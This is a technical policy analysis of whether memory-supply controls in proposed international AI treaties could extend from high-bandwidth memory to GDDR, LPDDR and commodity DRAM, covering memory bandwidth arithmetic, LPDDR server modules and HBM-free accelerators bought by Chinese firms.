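# Extending AI treaty memory controls from high-bandwidth memory to GDDR, LPDDR and commodity DRAM

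## Memory types and why verification proposals start with HBM

An international agreement to limit AI development would need a way for each party to check that the others comply. Software is easy to copy and hide, so most proposals focus on hardware and would have inspectors locate and count accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models. Accelerators need memory, and the fastest kind, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), comes from a few factories and goes almost entirely into AI hardware and supercomputers. That makes HBM production an attractive place to look for undeclared processors. But AI hardware also uses graphics memory (GDDR), low-power memory (LPDDR) and ordinary server memory (DDR), which also go into consoles, phones and PCs in very large numbers. Whether a verification regime could cover these types too depends first on how the four differ.

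### Cells, dies, packages and modules

All four memory types are forms of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers. A DRAM cell stores one bit as a small electrical charge in a capacitor, and a single transistor connects the capacitor to the wires that read and write it. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to keep reading and rewriting its cells, as often as every 32 milliseconds or so, according to the industry analysis *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024).

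A factory builds these cells by the billion on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies. A package is one or more dies in a protective housing with electrical contacts. A module, such as the memory stick in a desktop PC, is a small circuit board that carries several packages and plugs into a computer.

According to Patel and colleagues, almost all the differences between types of DRAM are in the circuits around the edge of the cell array. The cells are similar and the fabrication methods are broadly the same. An inspector who counts the wafers going into a DRAM factory therefore learns how much memory it can make but little about which kind. HBM is a partial exception because it needs tools that the other types do not.

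### Width, speed and placement

Memory bandwidth, the data a memory can move per second, follows from a simple formula:

bandwidth (GB/s) = pin speed (Gb/s) × number of data pins / 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. A designer can increase bandwidth by making each pin faster, as GDDR does, or by adding more pins, as HBM does. The table applies the formula to a common current speed grade of each memory type. Faster grades exist, but none brings another type close to HBM's bandwidth.

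| Type | Unit | Data pins | Pin speed (Gb/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | one stack | 2,048 | 11 | 11 × 2,048 / 8 = 2,816 |
| GDDR7 | one package | 32 | 28 | 28 × 32 / 8 = 112 |
| LPDDR5X | one package | 64 | 8.533 | 8.533 × 64 / 8 ≈ 68 |
| DDR5 | one module | 64 | 6.4 | 6.4 × 64 / 8 ≈ 51 |

The HBM4 result agrees with the bandwidth of over 2.8 TB/s that Micron, one of the three main HBM makers, gives for its own part. Sixteen of the GDDR7 packages together reach 1,792 GB/s, less than one HBM4 stack, and a large accelerator may carry eight stacks.

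HBM's width comes from how it is built. The maker stacks eight, twelve or more dies and connects them with through-silicon vias (TSVs), wires that run vertically through the silicon. More than a thousand wires link a stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, to the processor. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wiring that dense (Patel, Xie and Bennett, *Scaling the Memory Wall*, 2025), so the stack and processor sit side by side on an interposer, a finely wired layer inside the same package. The short distance also saves power. In 2024 Patel and colleagues put HBM at three or more times the cost of DDR5 per gigabyte, partly because the vias take up so much area that an HBM die is about twice the size of a DDR die of equal capacity. TechInsights (2026), a semiconductor analysis firm, estimates that HBM uses roughly three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5.

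GDDR packages sit on the circuit board around the processor. They offer a lot of bandwidth for the money but draw more power, and board layout limits how many fit. In the GDDR6X generation, this limited a graphics board's memory to roughly a tenth of the 480 GB of LPDDR5X available on Grace, Nvidia's server processor.

LPDDR saves power by keeping the wires to the processor short, which suits phones and laptops. It uses about a tenth as much energy per bit as DDR5 modules, according to 2024 figures from Patel and colleagues. Its weakness is error correction, which matters more as capacity grows. Grace has 512 GB of LPDDR5X on board and appears to reserve 32 GB for reliability. DDR5 sits furthest from the processor, on replaceable modules. It offers the largest capacities at a low cost per gigabyte, but the least bandwidth per unit.

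Because of these differences, the memory types are roughly divided by use. TechInsights' *Q2 2026 Memory Technology Review* (2026) assigns HBM to training, GDDR and LPDDR to inference (running a trained model) and to devices outside the data center, and DDR to system memory. If this division were strict, a regime concerned with training would need to monitor only HBM.

### Why AI processors need both capacity and bandwidth

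Memory capacity determines whether a model fits, and bandwidth determines how fast it can run. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model) fills 70 GB if each parameter is stored in one byte. It just fits on an Nvidia H100, a data-center accelerator introduced in 2022, which has 80 GB of HBM that delivers about 3 TB/s. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the processor has to read essentially all of the parameters, which takes about 23 milliseconds on the H100. The same read would take 1.4 seconds over one DDR5 module from the table. With twelve modules, one for each memory channel of a large server processor, it would take about 0.11 seconds, or five times as long as on the H100.

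Operators reduce this burden by serving many users together, since one pass over the parameters can produce a token for each user. But the processor also stores a record of each conversation so far, called the key-value cache, and rereads it for every new token. More users and longer conversations enlarge the cache, so the savings from serving users together depend on spare memory capacity. Patel and colleagues (2025) conclude that memory bandwidth limits most language-model inference and that the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data.

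Training uses memory differently. It processes many examples in each pass, so it does more arithmetic on each byte it reads, but it must hold gradients and other working data as well as the parameters. A developer who runs short of memory capacity can split the model across more accelerators, though this increases the traffic between them.

### What a verified agreement would limit

The most detailed draft text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation that argues for halting progress toward superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used to train AI models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of a training run. The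 agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. New training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from inspectors. Training below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted.

No one can measure from outside a building how many FLOP the chips inside have performed, so the draft also limits how much hardware anyone may hold unmonitored. The limit is set in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Any set of AI chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

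Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s by working back from the training caps. At 8-bit precision, where an H100 runs twice as fast as at 16-bit, and at half of peak speed, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, a cheater with a cluster just under the limit would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days but would need about two years to reach the prohibited threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

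All of these definitions rest on computing performance, and none mentions memory. Even the register of declared clusters, which would list the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnects of the chips, has no entry for it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that HBM matters for training but judge that it matters less than operations per second. There is a good case for their choice, because an accelerator short of memory bandwidth does less useful work than its rated speed suggests, so a limit on rated speed errs on the strict side. Developers also couldn't avoid the limit by switching to GDDR, since a cluster built with it counts for just as much as an equally fast one built with HBM.

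To enforce the limit, inspectors have to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips from the factory onward rather than searching for secret data centers. A determined state may hide a site well, and distributed training could let many small sites act as one large one, but the chip supply chain is narrow. In the simplest version, inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. In a more ambitious version, each chip proves its location, for instance by how quickly it responds to servers around the world, but this requires chips that resist tampering better than today's.

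Figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) support tracking chips from the production line, so that inspectors don't have to find them later. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Its catalogue of large data centers, built from permits, company documents and satellite images, accounted for only 15% of the total. Intelligence agencies would do better, but smaller sites leave fewer traces for anyone to find.

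### Memory as a second check

Chip tracking can miss processors that a state makes itself and does not declare. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) identify local manufacture as a way to evade customs checks, because chips that never cross a border do not appear in trade records. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory for advanced processors is not currently realistic. Diversion from a known factory seems more plausible, since some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used to make smartphone chips.

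Those hidden processors would still need memory. If the memory comes from different companies in different countries than the processors do, inspectors get a second chance to detect them. Dividing the number of HBM stacks a state can obtain by the number each accelerator carries gives the maximum number of accelerators it can finish.

Analysts already do this calculation for China. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary on US export controls, reports that Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million Samsung stacks before restrictions took effect in December 2024. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses eight stacks, so the stockpile would allow about 1.6 million accelerators, however many processor dies Huawei can make. The commentary also estimates that China will produce about 7 million units domestically in 2026, but describes this figure as highly uncertain. If 70% of finished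 chips work, that would be enough for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to the H100. (The commentary calls the units dies, but the arithmetic only works if they are complete stacks.) An inspector with access to factory records could make a much better estimate.

A count that began when an agreement took effect would miss memory a state had already stockpiled, so the parties would also have to declare existing stocks. The check is independent only if the processors and the memory have different makers under different governments. If Huawei makes the accelerators and CXMT, China's leading DRAM producer, makes the HBM, one government could conceal both.

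### What makes HBM suitable

Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, control 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers. In the RAND primer *High Bandwidth Memory*, Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026) also find that only three companies produce HBM at a globally competitive scale, and that the complex manufacturing steps take place in a handful of East Asian facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite this concentration as one reason inspectors could monitor chip production, or halt it if monitoring failed.

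The DRAM market as a whole is also concentrated, so concentration alone does not set HBM apart. The three largest suppliers held more than 95% of the entire market in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues. Shares vary by memory type and Chinese production is growing, but a regime that wanted to inspect every large maker of GDDR, LPDDR or DDR would still have few companies to visit.

The bigger difference is who buys the memory. HBM first appeared in a gaming graphics card, AMD's Fiji of 2015, and moved into data-center processors from 2016. It now has almost no consumer use, so a shipment of HBM stacks to a buyer with no declared accelerators would need explaining. Graphics cards and consoles everywhere use GDDR, phones use LPDDR, and PCs use DDR, so a shipment of any of these would not need explaining. A state that wanted 1,000 undeclared accelerators with sixteen GDDR packages each would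 need 16,000 packages, as many as go into 2,000 consoles with eight apiece, which is too few for any supplier to notice in its sales.

HBM also goes through a packaging step that the other memory types skip. A memory company makes the stacks, and a packaging plant joins them to the processor using advanced methods. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates this kind of packaging. Inspectors at the plant could match the stacks coming in against the accelerators going out. Ordinary electronics assemblers solder GDDR and LPDDR packages to boards, and anyone can plug a DDR module into a socket.

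Inspectors can also check for HBM production at the factory. To turn DDR capacity into HBM capacity, a company has to add equipment that etches and fills the vias and bonds the stacks. Inspectors can count this equipment, and Patel and colleagues note in their 2025 article that the industry measures HBM capacity by it. Inspectors would see far less change if a factory switched from DDR to LPDDR or GDDR, because the three are made in much the same way.

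The United States acted on some of the same reasoning in December 2024, when it extended its chip export controls to HBM, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* sets out. The rules covered loose stacks but exempted HBM already attached to a processor. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly used this exemption to get around the controls, loosely attaching Samsung stacks to very simple processors that complied with the rules so that buyers in China could remove the memory. AI Frontiers cites a later judgement that this route has closed. A treaty would need to count HBM inside finished chips as well as on its own, and a similar workaround would be much harder to detect with memory designed for ordinary circuit boards.

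### What existing proposals do about other memory

Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor HBM fabrication, along with logic chip fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. No published treaty proposal appears to do the same for GDDR, LPDDR or DDR. Koopmanschap and Barten categorize the measures in eight proposals, and none of their categories concerns a type of memory. Their analysis covers AI accelerators and leaves consumer graphics processors and CPUs to further research. A United Nations brief, *verification of frontier ai* (2025), lists memory as one possible measure of computing resources but does not develop the idea into a control on memory supply.

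The MIRI draft has a clause that might unintentionally cover ordinary DRAM. It defines "advanced computer chips" as integrated circuits made on a 28-nanometer process or better, and parties could not sell them to countries outside the agreement without authorisation. Read literally, this definition includes modern DRAM, which the large manufacturers make on processes well below 20 nanometers. But DRAM and logic companies measure their processes differently, so negotiators would have to settle whether the definition applies. Even if it does, the clause would do little for verification, because the draft leaves trade in such chips between parties unrestricted, and MIRI hopes that nearly every country will join.

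The draft's limit on clusters applies to any accelerator, whatever memory it uses, but its supply-chain checks target HBM. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could distinguish current AI chips from other products partly by their large HBM capacity. An accelerator with GDDR or LPDDR instead would count toward the limit but lack this identifying feature. Article VI could close this gap because it also covers "relevant hardware", a term to be defined in an annex that nobody has yet written.

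## LPDDR modules in AI servers

The drafters of that annex will have to decide how to treat LPDDR, because Nvidia's newest AI servers can hold more of it than HBM. The Vera Rubin NVL72, a single rack that works as one large computer, combines 72 Rubin accelerators with 36 Vera CPUs. Nvidia lists 20.7 TB of HBM4 for the accelerators and up to 54 TB of LPDDR5X for the CPUs. The CPUs' memory, called host memory, can be slower and cheaper than the accelerators' because the CPUs manage data and assign work while the accelerators do the AI arithmetic.

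### From soldered chips to modules

Nvidia's Grace uses LPDDR5X instead of the usual DDR modules, and Nvidia (2023) describes it as the first data-center CPU with a server-class version of this memory. In an article on Grace's architecture, Nvidia says that LPDDR5X provided up to 53% more bandwidth than eight channels of DDR5, at a similar cost and one-eighth of the power per GB/s. HBM2e, an older HBM generation, would have cost more than three times as much per gigabyte and allowed only one-eighth of the capacity.

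Nvidia soldered LPDDR memory beside the CPU, as phone makers do. Customers had to choose from a handful of fixed configurations, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron SOCAMM Memory Powers Next-Gen NVIDIA Grace GB300 Servers*. Soldered memory also makes repairs and upgrades difficult. Nvidia therefore developed SOCAMM (small outline compression attached memory module) with the memory makers. It is a replaceable board, 14 by 90 millimetres, that carries four LPDDR packages and lies flat in the server.

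The first version of SOCAMM never reached large-scale use. Nvidia had planned it for the GB300, a system in the generation before Rubin, but went back to existing LPDDR. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia postpones disruptive new SOCAMM memory tech* relays reports that the planned circuit board lost data and the modules overheated. By September 2025, Nvidia had reportedly replaced the design with SOCAMM2 (TrendForce, *NVIDIA Rumored to Ditch SOCAMM1 for Next-Gen SOCAMM2*, 2025). SOCAMM2 keeps the 694 contacts but raises the top speed from about 8.5 to 9.6 Gb/s per pin. JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, made SOCAMM2 an open standard, so several companies can make compatible modules.

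### What a module contains

In March 2026 Micron (2026) began shipping samples of a 256 GB SOCAMM2, the largest so far. Its basic unit is a die that holds 32 gigabits, or 4 gigabytes. Each package stacks sixteen of these dies, as HotHardware's *Micron Unveils First-Ever 256GB LPDDR5X SOCAMM2 For Huge Memory Capacity Gains* explains, and the module has four packages:

- one package: 16 × 4 GB = 64 GB
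- one module: 4 × 64 GB = 256 GB, from 64 dies
- one CPU with eight modules: 8 × 256 GB = 2,048 GB, or 2 TB
- one rack with 36 CPUs: 36 × 2 TB = 72 TB

Tom's Hardware's *Micron sampling first 256GB SOCAMM2 memory packages to customers* gives the same 72 TB for an NVL72 rack. Such a rack would contain 288 modules and 18,432 DRAM dies. Nvidia's own maximum of 54 TB corresponds to the earlier 192 GB module. Each module also carries voltage regulators and a small chip that identifies it to the server.

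Memory makers measure dies in gigabits and modules in gigabytes, and press reports sometimes confuse the two. SamMobile (2025) wrote that Nvidia had asked for up to 20 billion gigabytes of SOCAMM modules, half of them from Samsung. But a KB Securities analyst quoted in The Korea Times (2026) puts Samsung's half at 10 billion gigabits, which would make the whole order 20 billion gigabits, or 2.5 billion gigabytes. SamMobile's own chip count supports the smaller figure, since the 830 million 24-gigabit dies it mentions hold about 20 billion gigabits. An eightfold error would hide almost any diversion, so a treaty that required companies to declare memory would have to specify the unit.

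### How much power the modules save

Micron says that SOCAMM2 uses one-third of the power and one-third of the board area of equivalent RDIMMs, the standard DDR5 server modules. According to Micron's footnotes, the power figure comes from comparing a 128 GB SOCAMM2 with two 64 GB RDIMMs, so it does not apply directly to the 256 GB product. Samsung claims a smaller power saving of 55% for its modules, according to a report summarised by TrendForce.

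Micron also advertises a projection that a model starts answering long inputs 2.3 times faster with 2 TB of LPDDR per CPU than with 1.5 TB. This projection shows the benefit of extra capacity and does not compare LPDDR with DDR5.

LPDDR's percentage power savings are also smaller for a whole server than for its memory alone. In an earlier Micron test, LPDDR5X used up to 77% less memory power than DDR5 on two benchmarks, but on Llama 3 8B, a small language model, performance per watt for the whole system improved by only 10%. DDR5 is also improving. SlashGear's *This US Tech Brand Managed To Cram 512 GB Into One Stick* reports that Micron's new 512 GB DDR5 module draws 16 watts, while four 128 GB modules would draw 44. Data center operators short of power may still want a 10% gain, and other companies are following Nvidia in adopting LPDDR.

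### Adoption beyond Nvidia

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in accelerators, will use SOCAMM2 in Verano, a server CPU due in 2027. *A Look Ahead* (AMD, 2026) describes Verano as the host CPU for future AMD Instinct accelerators. *AMD 차세대 서버 CPU에 LPDDR5X…저전력 D램 수요 확대* (박, 2026) reported that AMD first showed the hardware publicly on 12 October 2026, at an industry conference in San Jose.

AMD expects ordinary servers to keep DDR5 as their standard memory for years rather than switch to LPDDR. DDR5 modules correct errors within each chip and across the module, and can often keep working when a component fails. LPDDR5X modules do not yet match this, so AMD thinks they may at first suit only selected uses, mainly where the software can recover from hardware faults. Even for servers with accelerators, AMD (2026) lists a version of its DDR5-based Venice CPU alongside Verano.

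Other AI chip designers are evaluating LPDDR too, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration, Highlighting Persistent LPDRAM Supply Constraints* (2026). JEDEC (2026) has previewed an extension of the next generation, LPDDR6, to data centers, with a path to LPDDR6 SOCAMM2 modules.

Nvidia also sells Vera CPUs on their own. Wccftech, a hardware news site, describes a rack of 256 Vera CPUs with up to 400 TB of LPDDR5X, more than seven times the maximum Nvidia lists for an NVL72. The rack contains no accelerators and therefore no HBM, so an inspector who finds hundreds of terabytes of LPDDR at a data center cannot conclude that accelerators are nearby.

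### How much LPDDR goes to AI servers

One NVL72 rack uses 54 TB of LPDDR, as much as about 4,600 phones with 12 GB each. Estimates of the worldwide total vary widely. The highest, reported by Parameter, comes from the US firm Citrini Research, which expects Nvidia to use 3.1 billion gigabytes in 2026 and 6.0 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure would be about 36% of world LPDDR supply and more than the two largest smartphone brands, Apple (3.0 billion) and Samsung (2.7 billion), use together.

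Nvidia may not get that much. TrendForce found in June 2026 that the three big memory makers' early plans for 2027 covered only about 60% of Nvidia's needs. If that shortfall applies to Citrini's figure, Nvidia would receive about 3.6 billion gigabytes, or 22% of world supply. *SOCAMM's Contraction Doesn't Signal Slowing Demand* (Park, 2026) reports that Daishin Securities expects Korean companies alone to supply 29 billion gigabits (also about 3.6 billion gigabytes) of LPDDR5X for this market in 2027, up from 18 billion gigabits in 2026. Micron's supply would be additional, so the total could be somewhat higher.

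The investment bank KeyBanc is more cautious. It estimates that Vera Rubin will take as much memory in 2026 as 100 to 150 million phones, or about 10% of the smartphone market, Saleem reports for Wccftech. All of these are forecasts, and most concern Nvidia alone. Together they suggest that AI servers will take between a fifth and a third of LPDDR output in 2027. Phones would still take more, but TrendForce thinks AI servers could overtake them between 2028 and 2030.

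### What inspectors can still detect

The use of LPDDR modules in AI servers does not weaken a control on HBM. Each Rubin accelerator has 288 GB of HBM4 with a bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s. A SOCAMM2 module has 128 data pins that each run at up to 9.6 Gb/s, so it delivers at most 9.6 × 128 / 8 ≈ 154 GB/s, and the eight modules on a Vera CPU deliver about 1.2 TB/s. Two Rubins share one Vera, so their HBM has more than 30 times the bandwidth of the LPDDR beside it. A state that could not get HBM could not finish these accelerators by adding LPDDR modules. Host memory can hold part of the data for a training run, but the accelerator still needs its own fast memory. Inspectors who count HBM stacks would still catch these accelerators, although they would miss any designed to work without HBM.

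A control on LPDDR would be much less effective against the same servers. A company that could not buy LPDDR could switch to a host CPU with DDR5, which would use somewhat more power. Inspectors also cannot work out the number of accelerators from the amount of LPDDR, as they can from HBM stacks, because the amount per accelerator is easy to change. In 2026, Nvidia reportedly replaced the 192 GB modules planned for the NVL72 with 96 GB modules to stretch a limited supply, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity as Memory Costs Near 29%* (2026). The same report includes a cost estimate for modules with a quarter of the planned capacity, or 48 GB. The table shows the effect of these cuts, counting 1,024 GB to the terabyte.

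| Module size | LPDDR per CPU | LPDDR per rack | LPDDR per accelerator | HBM per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 GB | 2 TB | 72 TB | 1,024 GB | 288 GB |
| 192 GB | 1.5 TB | 54 TB | 768 GB | 288 GB |
| 96 GB | 0.75 TB | 27 TB | 384 GB | 288 GB |
| 48 GB | 0.375 TB | 13.5 TB | 192 GB | 288 GB |

Halving the module size lets the same amount of LPDDR supply twice as many CPUs and, at two accelerators per CPU, twice as many accelerators. Park quotes an analyst at Mirae Asset Securities who says four times as many, but the fixed ratio allows only a doubling. The amount of HBM per accelerator stays the same.

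LPDDR in a data center no longer looks suspicious, which is the larger loss for verification. Before Grace, inspectors could have asked why a server company was buying phone memory. Now the buyer can say it is for host CPUs, and usually that will be true. A state building 1,000 undeclared accelerators with 128 GB of LPDDR each would need 125 TB, which is less than the maximum for three NVL72 racks and under a third of what one rack of Vera CPUs can hold.

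An operator could also hide the memory by overstating module sizes in its declarations. For example, it might report 100 NVL72 racks with 192 GB modules but install 96 GB modules, which would free 2,700 TB, enough for 21,600 such accelerators. Inspectors could detect the swap by checking module sizes inside the declared racks, but not from shipping records alone. To use the freed memory, the operator would also have to remove the packages from the spare modules or design accelerators that accept SOCAMM2.

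JEDEC developed SOCAMM2 modules specifically for AI in data centers, and they are too large for phones, so an inspector can infer that a shipment of them is bound for servers or, in some cases, AI workstations. The size of the shipment indicates how many CPUs the buyer can equip, but not how many accelerators. The destination of loose LPDDR packages is harder to infer, since they could go to a phone factory, a module maker or a company that solders memory onto server boards.

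## Accelerators that use GDDR or LPDDR in place of HBM

Some server boards with soldered LPDDR carry accelerators rather than CPUs. Intel and Qualcomm have both designed AI accelerators that use LPDDR and no HBM, and Nvidia sells AI cards that use GDDR7, as its gaming cards do. Inspectors who count only HBM stacks would miss all of these. How much that matters depends on what the products can do, how many are sold, and how easily a state could switch to them if a treaty restricted HBM.

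### Which products have shipped

In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip with 128 GB of GDDR7 meant to accompany its Rubin accelerators. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, expected it to force Nvidia's competitors to rethink their plans. By March 2026 Nvidia had withdrawn it without bringing it to market. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-center computing business, told reporters that the company wanted to concentrate on another chip, the Groq 3 LPU, but that the CPX was "still a good idea", according to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026). Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap* reports that a similar product may appear with Nvidia's Feynman generation in 2028.

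The LPU has no HBM either. It uses SRAM, a faster but bulkier memory on the processor die, so there are no memory packages for an inspector to count. But each chip holds only about 500 MB, so a rack of 256 holds 128 GB, less than half as much as a single Rubin. Buck said running a large model on LPUs alone takes too many chips to be economical. Nvidia therefore pairs them with Rubin racks, which inspectors could find by their HBM.

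Nvidia's RTX Pro cards use processors from the same family as its gaming cards and plug into a standard slot in a workstation or server. The RTX Pro 6000, with 96 GB of GDDR7, is on sale. A newer card for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 5500, should reach buyers in early 2027.

Qualcomm's AI200 card has 768 GB of LPDDR, which Qualcomm (2025) presents as a cheaper way to run large models. NAND Research's *Qualcomm AI200 & AI250* reports that sales are planned for 2026, but Qualcomm does not appear to have confirmed any deliveries. The first customer, the Saudi company Humain, plans 200 MW of Qualcomm systems from 2026, according to Reporter.gr's *Qualcomm*. At 140 kW per rack, that is enough power for about 1,430 racks, or 80,000 cards. *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* (James, 2026) reports that Qualcomm is also planning accelerators for China that stay below US export thresholds.

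Intel's Crescent Island accelerator uses LPDDR5X. According to *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026), Intel's own card has 160 GB of memory, and other companies can build versions with up to 480 GB. Intel planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026, and TechSpot expects general availability in 2027. Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo, an older Chinese inference card, uses LPDDR4X.

The table sets these products beside two HBM accelerators. Peak computing is in petaFLOPS, or 10^15 operations per second, at 4-bit or 8-bit precision.

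| Accelerator | Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Peak computing | Operations per byte | Break-even tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 288 | 20.5 | 33.3 (4-bit) | 1,620 | 410 |
| Nvidia H100 | HBM3 | 80 | 3.4 | 1.98 (8-bit) | 580 | 290 |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX (dropped) | GDDR7 | 128 | 2.0 | 20 (4-bit) | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | GDDR7 | 96 | 1.8 | about 2 (4-bit) | 1,100 | 280 |
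| Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 | GDDR7 | 84 | 1.4 | not reported | – | – |
| Intel Crescent Island | LPDDR5X | 160–480 | 1.5 | 1.3 (8-bit) | 870 | 430 |
| Qualcomm AI200 | LPDDR5X | 768 | 7.4 | not reported | – | – |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | LPDDR4X | 128 | 0.55 | 0.62 (8-bit) | 1,130 | 560 |

Published figures for Rubin's bandwidth vary slightly, and the table uses the 20.5 TB/s given by Patel and colleagues. Two other entries are calculated. Nvidia's B200, an HBM accelerator, has a computing performance of about 10 petaFLOPS at 4-bit precision, and Patel and colleagues put the RTX Pro 6000 at 20% of that, or about 2 petaFLOPS. Qualcomm lists 414 TB/s for a rack of 56 AI200 cards, or about 7.4 TB/s per card.

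The AI200's bandwidth is more than twice the H100's, so LPDDR can compete with HBM if a designer uses enough of it. At 9.6 Gb/s per pin, a package with 64 data pins delivers about 77 GB/s. Each card would need about 96 of these packages to reach its total bandwidth, presumably spread over several processors. If each held 8 GB, the packages would also provide the card's 768 GB of memory.

The figure of 1.5 TB/s for Crescent Island's memory bandwidth comes from Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products*, which covers Intel's announcement of 12 October 2026. Earlier estimates from leaked designs were less than half as high. Twenty packages of the same width would be enough for 1.5 TB/s.

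### Why makers leave out HBM

A language model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, the processor can work on all the prompt's tokens at once. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and has to reread the model's parameters for each one. Prefill therefore does far more arithmetic on each byte it reads.

The last two columns of the table make this precise. In one pass over a model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, but the processor has to read it from memory only once. The arithmetic takes as long as the reading when

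break-even tokens = operations per byte × bytes per parameter / 2

At 4-bit precision a parameter takes half a byte, so the Rubin CPX breaks even at 10,000 × 0.5 / 2 = 2,500 tokens. A 10,000-token prompt would keep the chip's arithmetic units fully busy. The chip would use about 1/2,500 of its peak performance when decoding for a single user.

This formula ignores the key-value cache and assumes that every token uses every parameter. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they need longer prompts or more users to make full use of the arithmetic units. In an illustration by Patel and colleagues, a system reaches that point only when prompts exceed about 32,000 tokens.

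A Rubin leaves most of its HBM bandwidth unused during prefill. HBM accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers. GDDR7 costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM, and Patel and colleagues estimate that the total memory cost of a Rubin CPX is one-fifth of a Rubin's.

The CPX also needed neither HBM's advanced packaging nor NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia's accelerators. Leaving out NVLink saves a data-center owner about $8,000 per processor. Prefill doesn't need NVLink because processors can split a model's layers into a pipeline, each passing a small result to the next. For DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, Patel and colleagues calculate that the CPX's ordinary PCIe connection could carry the results for 18.3 million tokens per second, while the processor could compute at most about 268,000.

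Another reason to use LPDDR5X is that it lets Intel avoid competing for scarce HBM and advanced packaging, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel details long-awaited Crescent Island AI GPU at Computex* (2026) points out. It also offers more capacity per card, which Intel considers increasingly important. According to Intel's figures, reported by ServeTheHome (2026), the weights of the Kimi K2 model take up about seven times as much memory as those of the older Llama 2 70B, but the processor reads only about a quarter as many bytes per token. Such a model needs a lot of memory but less bandwidth than its size suggests.

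Intel optimised Crescent Island for prefill too, according to HotHardware's *Intel Crescent Island GPU Flexes 32 Xe3P Cores, 480GB LPDDR5X*. For decode, Intel recommends speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. This turns part of decode into work that resembles prefill.

These products could also be used for training. Training also processes thousands of tokens in each pass, so by the break-even formula it should keep a GDDR card's arithmetic units busy. Apart from the CPX, the products in the table with known figures have a ratio of computing to bandwidth within about a factor of two of the H100's. An RTX Pro 6000 has roughly half the computing power and bandwidth of an H100, and slightly more memory.

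Training on such cards is harder mainly because the connections between them are slow. Accelerators in a training run must combine their gradients after each step, and many ways of splitting a model require far more communication than a pipeline does. The CPX's connection would have carried about 1 terabit per second in each direction, compared with 14.4 for a Rubin. Chinese companies had the same problem with gaming cards in 2024, when slow links made it hard to compensate for weaker chips by adding more of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*.

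### Chinese purchases in 2026

China has bought far more HBM-free hardware for AI than anyone else is known to have bought. In 2024, most of it came from workshops that took the processors off thousands of gaming cards a month and mounted them on new boards. By 2026, China's largest technology companies were placing the orders.

The Financial Times, citing industry insiders, reported that Chinese technology companies had bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards during the year (via Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*). The cards were mostly the RTX Pro 6000D, the RTX Pro 5000 and the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card.

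The RTX 5090, RTX Pro 5000 and 6000D all use GDDR7. The RTX 5090 has a bandwidth of about 1,790 GB/s and the RTX Pro 5000 about 1,340 GB/s. Nvidia kept the 6000D just under 1,400 GB/s to meet a US export limit. The report describes the purchases as compliant with US export controls, but other coverage lists the RTX 5090 as restricted, so some of those cards may have reached China through the grey market.

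According to the same report, the cards are weaker than Huawei's Ascend 910C in most respects but useful for simpler AI work such as prefill. Buyers also like them because they run CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, for which Chinese companies have already written much of their software. The main reason for buying them, however, was a shortage of AI chips. China expected a supply of up to 3.5 million domestic AI chips in 2026, about 1 million of them made abroad, against demand far above 5 million.

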